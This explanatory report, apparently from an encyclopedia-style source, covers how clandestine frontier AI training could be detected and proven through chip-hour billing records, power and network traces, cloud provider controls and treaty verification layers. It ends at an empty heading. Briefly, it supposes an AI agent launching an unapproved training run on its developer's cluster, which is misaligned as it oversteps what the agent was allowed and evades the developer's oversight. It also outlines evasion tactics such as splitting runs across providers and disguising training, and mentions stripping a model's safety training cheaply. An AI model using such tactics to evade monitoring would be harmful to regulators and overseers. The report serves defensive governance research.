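# Detecting and Proving Clandestine Frontier AI Training: Compute Monitoring, Cloud Controls and Forensic Evidence

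## What clandestine training is and what traces it leaves

Clandestine training is the training of an AI model while hiding it from a party entitled to know about it: a regulator, a treaty partner, a cloud provider or the owner of the machines. Most of the worry is about frontier models, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day at many tasks. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which supply the processing power known as "compute". Searches for a hidden run usually focus on compute, because chips that fill buildings and draw electricity are harder to hide than data and code that fit on a disk.

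A training run is clandestine if it is hidden from someone who has a right to know about it. A company that keeps its next model secret only from competitors does not meet that definition. The right to know can lapse. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication) until the government rescinded the order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre).

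### Who hides training, and from whom

A state may sign an agreement that limits AI development and then break it, deceiving its treaty partners and any inspectors they send. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to cheat: running something undeclared in a data centre that the partners know about, or assembling chips in places that they don't. Inspectors with measuring devices, intelligence services or a whistleblower could notice. Cheating by a state is probably the hardest case, since the state may control the chips, the building and the police. Rahman and Tajdari point out that whoever operates the hardware also controls all the software on it, so the machines' reports about themselves are worth little unless something in the hardware prevents tampering.

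A company may hide a run from a regulator to avoid a legal duty or an export control. It can underreport the run or not report it at all. It can also rent chips in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists as a way around any scheme that relies on tracing hardware shipments. Or it can divide the run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring, a term borrowed from money laundering, where people split deposits for the same reason. Each provider could notice its own part, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that finding the whole run is "challenging" unless the providers share information.

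Clandestine training can also take place on rented or stolen cloud capacity. A tenant (a paying customer) may tell the provider that it is serving a chatbot when it is training a model. Unlike an operator, the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hardware, so the provider can take readings that the tenant can't alter. An intruder with stolen credentials deceives both the provider and the legitimate account holder, who has a good chance of noticing because they receive the bill.

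An employee or an AI agent (a system that acts by itself, for instance by launching experiments) may also use a developer's own cluster for a run that nobody approved. This deceives the developer, and may deceive the regulator too. Nobody has to buy or rent anything. A detector that recognises training is of little use here, because the cluster exists to train models and the detector would constantly flag approved runs. The developer needs to know whether someone with the authority to do so approved this particular job. The people best placed to notice an unapproved run are those who allocate the chips, or a colleague whose own work has slowed down.

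### How a large run works

A training run repeats one step over and over. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, at each position in a text. In the backward pass, the chips use the errors to calculate how each weight (one of the numbers that make up the model) should change. Different chips process different examples, so they exchange their results over a fast network and apply a common update.

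*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as taking about a second. Power is high while the chips calculate and lower while they exchange results. The chips stay synchronized because no step can finish until the slowest GPU has done its share. One overheating chip or congested network link therefore slows the whole cluster.

Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about one hardware failure every 30 minutes. Developers therefore regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Erben and colleagues also report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In July 2024 xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. State-of-the-art training runs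 usually lasted two to four months.

Inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. Serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the workload keeps changing and, according to Kimpson and colleagues, lacks the steady rhythm of training. They infer this from how the software schedules requests and had no measurements from a real facility with many GPUs. Inference can also run on smaller clusters spread out near users, whereas developers have mostly wanted their training chips in one place.

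The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. After the main phase of training, developers often have a model generate large amounts of text, which is inference, and then train it further on that text. A verifier who sees a cluster running inference therefore can't conclude that nobody there is improving a model.

### How much compute, and for how long

Two formulas cover most of what an outsider needs. The first gives the compute *C* of a run:

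*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (weights) that are active for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would need about 10^26 FLOP.

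The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) compares the formula with a fuller count of operations on such models, and the ratio of the two stayed close to one however few of the parts were active. Long texts cause some error because the formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

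The second formula starts from the hardware. Compute equals the number of chips *n*, times the peak speed *H* of each chip, times the share *U* of that peak that the run achieves (its utilisation), times the duration *T*. Solving for the duration gives:

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *H* × *U*)

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) give both methods to providers who must estimate their own training compute, and allow an error of up to 30%. An outsider who has to guess some of the inputs will be less accurate. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two.

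A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s would take about 146 days at 40% utilisation. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the cluster performs 20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40, or about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by this rate gives 12.6 million seconds.

The 40% utilisation figure is the weakest assumption in this example. It fits Llama 3.1, for which Meta reported 38–43% according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But in a calibration in *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one type of language model into another, the chip hours reported by the developers of LLaDA imply a utilisation of only 23.9%. At that rate the example run would take about 245 days. Either 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak speed, or a cluster of 40,000 chips would shorten the run to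 73 days if utilisation stayed at 40%. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take less than 15 days on the original cluster, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss it entirely.

By the same arithmetic, an intruder or insider who got hold of 1,000 H100s for a week would have about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, roughly a four-hundredth of the run above. That is in the range the Commission lists for models with around one billion parameters, which are nowhere near the frontier. It may still be enough to alter a frontier model if the person already has the weights, because changing a model can take far less compute than making it. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a project in which the final stages of training took about 4,000 of some 250,000 GPU hours. That project was small, and frontier developers may well spend a larger share on those stages.

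The duration formula, which assumes 40% utilisation, also underestimates how long a given amount of compute takes in these late stages, because generating text and waiting for evaluations leave the chips partly idle.

### The traces, in the order they arise

The earliest trace is the purchase or rental of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under the restrictions of a proposed treaty would cost about $441 million, and that one at 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion. Spending this much takes time and leaves orders, contracts and bank transfers behind. Erben and colleagues think developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before a run and test smaller versions of the model two to six weeks before it, though they stress that they are inferring this as outsiders. Insiders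 and intruders skip this stage because they use chips that someone else has already paid for.

A training run leaves traces in the cluster's power use and network traffic. Kimpson and colleagues' power model allows 1,100 watts per accelerator at full load, including overhead. At that rate, a run on 20,000 chips draws about 22 megawatts for months. That amount of power shows that the chips are in heavy use, and its regular rise and fall with each step suggests that they are being used for training. Network traffic shows a matching pattern because the chips exchange updates at the end of every step.

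A training run generates logs throughout. Job schedulers record who started which job and when, chips report their temperature and utilisation, and cloud providers record usage for billing. Logs are more detailed than power readings but easier to destroy, and their value as evidence depends on who kept them.

Clandestine training also leaves witnesses. Engineers repair the cluster, accountants approve the spending, and researchers notice that colleagues have moved to another building. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing and interviews as separate layers of verification, partly because neither needs new technology. They concede that nobody knows how well these would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

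The finished weights remain after the operator has put the chips to other work and deleted the logs. If the model is released or leaks, analysts can sometimes infer parts of its history from the weights. But the weights are also easy to hide. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters occupies 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### Who owns the machines

Which of these traces an outsider can see depends heavily on who owns the data centre. Many AI developers rent computing power from a cloud provider. Under an arrangement called infrastructure as a service, the provider owns the buildings, chips and network, while the customer installs its own software on the rented machines and controls them remotely. Customers who only pay to use a finished model over the internet never control the chips. The three best-known providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft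 Azure and Google Cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also lists Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent among the largest.

Hidden training is easier to detect when the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, because the provider is a second company with its own records and interests. It knows who pays, how many chips they have and for how long. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably recognise large-scale training from data it mostly collects already. The provider can also cut the customer off. It generally can't see the customer's code or data, so it might establish that a large run took place without learning what the model was for.

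A developer that owns its data centres has no separate provider observing its work. The developer, which may be hiding a training run, also controls the power meter, the logs and the staff. Meta, for example, supplies most of its own compute. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google are intermediate cases, because the provider has a stake in its customer's success. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of its own chips, so that a company can't avoid them by being its own provider. This would close the legal gap, but there would still be no independent witness.

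Three defences build on these traces. The first is to notice large allocations of chips while there is still time to stop the run. The second is to make cloud providers check who their customers are and limit what those customers can do, which some governments have tried to require by law. The third is to preserve evidence that can show afterwards who trained what, and where.

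## The argument for these three defences

Frontier training needs chips that are scarce and easy to count, and a developer has to buy, rent or assign them before a run can begin. A company that rents out chips can withdraw them. If nobody stops the run in time, records of it can support a punishment, and the prospect of punishment may deter the next developer. Researchers have defended each step of this argument, usually while arguing for some other scheme. Their work doesn't establish that these three defences should come before all others, and at least one paper favours different measures.

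### The premises

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with hardware. It rates compute, data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, whether their holder can exclude other users, how easily they can be measured, and how concentrated their supply is. Compute rates "high" on all four properties and is the only resource to rate "high" on any. These ratings are judgements, but solid facts support the one for supply. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML makes. The paper also estimates that AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government could track them without monitoring personal computers.

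The hardware premise was only partly true even in 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Supply may also become less concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the time left to require a few manufacturers to build controls into their chips is shrinking.

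The second premise is that acquiring the chips is an early and visible act. A customer can't rent thousands of GPUs without the provider knowing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates providers' billing and usage records as a monitoring tool that is ready now. These records have gaps, for instance when a customer splits a run among several providers. A company that builds its own data centre needs permits, a large power supply and up to several billion dollars. But Sastry and colleagues concede that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't reveal which models are in it. Shavit adds that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for public benefit. A large allocation of chips is therefore a reason to ask questions but proves little by itself.

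The third premise, that providers can cut off access, follows from the physical nature of chips. Two users can't use the same capacity at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect it. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm this way, and Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They are less confident that providers will use this power, because a cloud company earns money by granting access. They would rather have regulators set the conditions and providers apply them. These controls don't work against a developer that owns its chips.

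The last premise is that evidence deters violations. Shavit assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who would gain by breaking the rules but will do so only if they can still appear compliant. Good records would deter such a developer even if nobody could have stopped the run. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states, which may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same. The premise seems right for a company with assets and executives within reach of a court, but it is much weaker for a government that expects a powerful model to be worth more than it would lose to sanctions.

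### What a delay costs

The example run in the previous section, 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, takes 146 days. If the cluster works at a steady rate, the share of the run complete when someone stops it is the delay in days divided by 146. The delay includes both the time it takes to raise an alarm and the time it takes to act on it.

| Days until someone stops the run | 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100s |
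| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| 7 | 5% | 10% | 48% |
| 30 | 21% | 41% | finished |
| 90 | 62% | finished | finished |

Proposed detection methods cover most of this range. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter caught at least 87% of hidden runs within a day, even when the operator used the most effective disguise tested. Shavit's chip inspection scheme is much slower. His main calculation is for catching a run within 30 days of its end, although he notes that inspectors could catch one partway through if they set a lower threshold and sampled chips continuously.

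Even 5% of a frontier run is a lot of compute. After seven days the cluster has performed about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the 3.3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. After 90 days it has performed 6.2 × 10^25, close to the estimate for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A model from an interrupted run may still be worth keeping, though it is probably worse than a finished one trained with the same compute, because its developer chose its size and training schedule for a longer run.

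Longer runs give a detector more time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that frontier language models' training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer who trains for longer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. The longest sensible run is

*T* = 1 / (*g_H* + *g_S*)

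where *g_H* and *g_S* are the yearly growth rates of hardware and software efficiency, expressed as natural logarithms. Epoch AI's central estimates are that hardware improves by 1.35 times a year and software by three times, which gives 1 / (0.30 + 1.10), or 0.71 years.

Under a treaty that slowed progress, a hidden run could sensibly last much longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* applies the same reasoning to a strict treaty, with a small extra term for growing budgets, and gets 740 days. In that time, a developer could complete the example run on about 4,000 H100s. Only 12% of the run would be complete after a 90-day delay, but inspectors would have a much smaller cluster to find.

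Stopping a run doesn't erase it, because the developer has been saving checkpoints throughout and any copy that has left the cluster survives the shutdown. A developer stopped on day 90 who finds another 20,000 chips needs only 56 more days to finish. Similarly, Shavit argues that once a finished model's weights exist, their holder can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Detecting a run without seizing the weights may therefore only delay the result.

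The timing of detection affects how large a penalty must be. Suppose a developer values the finished model at *G* and would suffer a penalty *L* if someone proved the violation, which happens with probability *p*. If the authorities stop the run and seize every copy, the developer gets *G* only by escaping detection, so the penalty deters when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If detection comes too late and the developer keeps the model either way, *p* × *L* must be greater than *G*. At an 80% chance of detection and proof, the penalty must exceed a quarter of the model's value in the first case and 1.25 times its value in the second. Late detection therefore requires a far heavier penalty to have the same effect, although this calculation leaves out the cost of the run.

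### Why each defence needs the others

Detecting an undeclared training run is of little use to someone who can't act on it. An inspector may see from a power meter that a run is under way but be unable to stop it because no agreement lets anyone order a shutdown. A shutdown order can also fail in practice.

A cloud provider may have the opposite problem. If the law requires it to cut off clandestine training but the provider can't recognise it, it will either do nothing or interrupt lawful customers.

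Suppose a provider notices a suspicious run and ends it, but keeps no records. The customer says it was serving a chatbot, takes its latest checkpoint to a second provider and continues training. Nobody can fine the customer, and the second provider has no good reason to turn it away. If the customer was telling the truth and sues, the first provider would also struggle to justify ending the run.

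A duty to keep records can strengthen the other two defences. Shavit compares his scheme to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. If a developer has to produce records on request, the regulator can resolve an ambiguous alarm more easily by asking for them, and a refusal gives it grounds to act.

### Other defences that might come first

Export controls act earlier than any of these, because a developer who can't get chips can't train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that strong export controls on AI chips, together with very strong security for model weights, might make an international agreement unnecessary in the short term. This would work if the two measures preserved the United States' lead, because the US government could then control frontier development through domestic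 law. The weights need protection because anyone who stole them would have a frontier model without having to train one.

But a domestic law has to be enforced against domestic companies, and neither measure would reveal a hidden run on chips that a company lawfully owns or rents. Countries and companies can also evade export controls. Sastry and colleagues describe smuggling, the use of chips that the rules don't cover, and the rental of cloud capacity. They also warn that controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain.

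Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can uncover clusters that have no outside provider. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists both among the most effective measures, along with chip tracking and limits on unregistered hardware. Its analysis covers a developer that buys chips and spreads them over many small sites, so its conclusions may not apply to rented capacity. For state-backed projects, Scher and Thiergart also prefer chip tracking. They think secret data centres may be hard to find, and that distributed training will let many sites work together.

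Baker and colleagues offer the broadest comparison. They divide verification into checking that declared computing is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent layers that could do both.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what the chips did | Technical problems remain unsolved, and a chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
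| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, while trusted computers check declared work | Could work with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected, non-public channels | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay |
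| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | One state may be able to do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they recommend using several so that each can compensate if others fail. They also expect that cheats could get round the first three until substantial research is done.

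Customer checks by cloud providers are not one of the six, probably because the framework is meant to work against states determined to hide a violation, and such a state could order its own cloud companies to help. But preserved evidence is central to the chip-based layer and to the checks on declared work.

The best argument for starting with the three defences is that parts of them could be in use soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates customer identity checks as feasible in the near term. For meters built into chips, it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have them. Whistleblower programmes don't need new hardware either, so cloud controls have no advantage over them in readiness. Cloud controls do, however, make it possible to stop a run without sending anyone to the building.

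### Whether dangerous models will keep needing large runs

The weakest premise is that making a dangerous model will always take a large training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that this compute falls by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the same current rate if no treaty slows progress.

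If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The 20,000 H100s in the example could train it in just over five days, so an alarm on day seven would come too late. A developer could also spread the work over 146 days and use about 740 chips. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the yearly rate, the same run would need about 2,500 chips, and at the high end fewer than 100. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for runs that use thousands of chips over several months, so at the central estimate this run would fall outside their scope.

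Inspections would also become more expensive. Shavit calculates that if there were ten million AI chips in the world, inspectors would have to sample some 6,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 77,000 a year for a run of about 10^25. The number of samples is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so for a model of fixed capability it would triple every year as the compute needed to train the model fell by two-thirds.

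Some dangerous capabilities may not require a large training run. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 operations to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Monitoring for large allocations of chips would not have detected either project.

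Sastry and colleagues reply that although efficiency makes it cheaper to match an old model, the best model keeps getting more expensive to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, monitoring large runs catches those abilities when they are new and society has had the least time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues also expected the leading companies to become more secretive about their algorithms, so efficiency gains may reach a clandestine developer late.

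This is a good reply if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as in a military rivalry. It is less convincing if the danger doesn't depend on who is ahead. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is still dangerous when a better model exists. In such cases, Sastry and colleagues think society should use the largest models to develop defences before the same abilities become cheap. Compute monitoring then gives people time, perhaps a few years for each new capability, and its value depends on how they use it.

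The reply also assumes that lawful developers keep building larger models. Under a treaty that stopped them, the largest permitted run would stay the same size while a cheat's methods kept improving. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes software would still become 50% more efficient each year under a strict treaty. At that rate, the compute needed for today's 10^26 FLOP model would fall to 10^25 in a little under six years, compared with about two years at the current pace. The treaty would have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same capability. Regulators who only want to cover the frontier need to raise their threshold instead. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because ordinary models were catching up with it.

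## What billing records and compute thresholds can reveal

A compute threshold works only if someone can measure how much compute a developer has used. Cloud providers already measure most of it, because they charge by the chip and by the hour. Heim and colleagues studied what else providers collect, using published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They argued that these data would probably reveal a workload's type and how much compute it uses, but they didn't test this on a provider's records.

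### What providers already record

The data differ in how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Data | Examples | Who collects them | Could a customer falsify or change them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Providers generally | Yes, much of them |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Providers generally | Very difficult or impossible |
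| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Providers generally, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Server and chip readings | Utilisation of each chip, memory traffic | Some providers | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, settings | Normally nobody | Not applicable |

A provider can therefore be nearly certain that somebody used 20,000 chips for 100 days but less certain who it was, which is a problem for a regulator that needs to identify the user.

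A provider can infer a lot about the type of workload from the order itself, since few customers need tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to also be recognisable by its fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of traffic between the chips, and little traffic with the internet. They suggest that each provider list the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, and collect examples of known workloads on each. A customer who rents one of these configurations would have to prove their identity and declare its intended use. The provider would then compare the declaration with its readings and investigate if they didn't match.

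Automated classifiers could do some of this comparison. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95% accuracy on research data, but they think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The features these classifiers use would also need regular updating, because new algorithms and chips change what training looks like from outside.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

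Suppose a customer's invoices add up to 48 million hours on H100 chips, the equivalent of running 20,000 chips for 100 days. At its peak 16-bit speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, an H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The customer could therefore have performed at most 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that number format.

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, so the true figure will be lower unless the customer used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak. The provider can't rule that out from the invoices. Scher and Thiergart note that developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats, so they reject the common idea that low precision is a sign of inference. The table uses the utilisation rates from the first section, 40% for a well-run cluster and 24% for a less efficient one.

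| Number format | Utilisation | Compute from 48 million chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 24% | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16-bit | 40% | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 100% (upper limit) | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The first three estimates differ by a factor of more than three and fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the former US executive order. All three exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they assume the customer used all the compute for one model. If the customer split it into ten equal runs, each would use 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the EU threshold.

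Direct measurements can narrow the range. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and providers can also estimate activity from memory traffic or, more roughly, power draw. Traffic between servers helps show whether they were working on the same job. Even a perfect count would give only an upper limit on the compute used for the finished model, because some operations may have gone into other work.

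Billing data are much better at clearing a customer than at proving a violation. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can't exceed 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP even at full 8-bit speed, so they can't have crossed the EU threshold on those chips. A provider could set aside most of its customers this way and look closely at the rest.

These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the calculation used here, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator who watched only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs above the threshold.

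### What providers could do with the data

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, a provider protects the model weights, training data and algorithms that customers keep on its machines. They think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

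A provider acting as a record keeper stores information about its customers and what they used, mostly data it already has. Investigators can use these records after an incident to find out who was responsible. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping from reporting. In their scheme, most records would stay with the provider until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, although the law might require providers to report very large training runs as they happen.

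Verification takes more work because the provider has to check that customers are who they claim to be and that their workloads match their declarations. It might check the riskiest customers continuously and spot-check the others. It can't yet verify finer details, such as which dataset a customer used to train a model, without seeing confidential material. Some recent chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove such a detail without revealing anything else, but developers have not fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

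As an enforcer, a cloud provider can close an account, reduce the number of chips, or refuse to supply a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Blocking a particular model is much harder, since the provider can't see which model a customer is running. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a government that controls exports of physical chips can't directly control where buyers send them next. A cloud provider, however, keeps the chips and can withdraw access later.

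### Adding up a divided run

Everything so far concerns one customer with one provider. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) ask whether providers could still catch a developer who tries to stay below the threshold. Fist was also a main contributor to Heim and colleagues' paper, and the new work builds on that paper's proposal, so it isn't an independent check.

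They consider three kinds of compute structuring. A developer can cut a run into consecutive jobs, each continuing from the last one's partly trained weights. It can spread the run over several accounts or providers that work at the same time and exchange updates. Or it can disguise training as another workload, such as inference or a weather simulation.

Their argument rests on five assumptions:

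- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, compute and network traffic.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

The last assumption defines success. Seferis and Fist call the situation "effectively safe" if detection forces a developer to take three years or more to finish hidden training, because frontier models will have advanced by then. They don't claim that anyone can make hidden training impossible.

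Their method first classifies each job by comparing its total compute, its compute per second and the network bandwidth between its servers with a threshold for each. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is not training. They suggest a total compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the US order, so that it also catches fragments of large runs.

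The method then combines one customer's jobs, looking at every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest:

1. Collect all the jobs that might be training.
2. Add up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Add up combinations of both.

If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the average rate of computing exceeds a limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that a developer who obeyed it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a 10^26 FLOP model and a three-year period, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, equivalent to some 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation.

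The rate limit is the main safeguard against splitting a training run into consecutive jobs. If a developer divided the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s into 20 jobs of about a week each, every job would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, and the total would reach 10^26 only at the end. But the cluster would compute at more than seven times the rate limit from the first day, so the customer would go on the list during the first job. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record rates as well as totals for the same reason.

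Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can disguise training only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic or pointless calculations. The training still needs its compute, speed and bandwidth, so the job exceeds the thresholds.

To detect a training run split across simultaneous jobs, Seferis and Fist rely on the traffic between the jobs. In ordinary training, each group of chips sends an amount of data comparable to the model's size after every step. For an 810-gigabyte model such as Llama 3.1 405B, each group would send about 81 petabytes (81 million gigabytes) over 100,000 steps. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, which would leave 162 terabytes. They think the traffic would be detectable even after a 1,000-fold reduction, partly because the exchanges would happen at regular intervals and partly because a normal training job has no reason to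 exchange data with the outside world.

They find that the method fails in one case, when a developer trains the parts of a model separately, with almost no data passing between them, and combines them at the end. They cite researchers who trained the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model this way, though at a scale far below the frontier.

### How well the argument holds up

Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions and don't test the method on real or simulated jobs. They explain that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. Their conclusion that the method is "likely feasible" is therefore a judgement about its design and doesn't include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

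The method flags jobs mainly for their size, which a disguise doesn't reduce. Rahman and Tajdari are therefore only partly right that the whole defence fails if a tenant can disguise training well enough to fool each provider. The method also flags large jobs that aren't training. Under the rate limit calculated above, any customer who keeps 2,700 H100s busy is flagged, including one who only serves a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few such customers and would rather inspect too many than miss a dangerous run. The method narrows the search, but an inspector must still classify the flagged workloads and decide which customer is lying, and a good disguise makes that harder.

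The traffic argument has a similar weakness. Spread over 100 days, 162 terabytes averages about 150 megabits per second, which is not much for a company that rents thousands of chips. The traffic is suspicious only if the provider already suspects training. The experiments behind the 500-fold reduction date from 2023 and 2024 and used four groups of eight chips to train models with at most a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist see this small scale as a reason to doubt that the technique would work at the frontier. They also recommend repeating the analysis as the technique improves.

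Identifying customers seems to be the weakest point. The method adds up each customer's jobs, so when a developer rents through several companies, it combines their jobs only if the providers discover the common owner. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that one actor may be coordinating many apparently separate customers. Heim and colleagues suggest copying a practice from banks, which may commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers and the people who ultimately own them. This is affordable when only a handful of customers can train frontier models. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI tools are making forged identity documents easier to produce.

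The definition of "effectively safe" also limits the result. A model that arrives three years late may be harmless in a commercial race, but if a treaty held back everyone else, it might be the most capable model in the world.

### Capable models below the threshold

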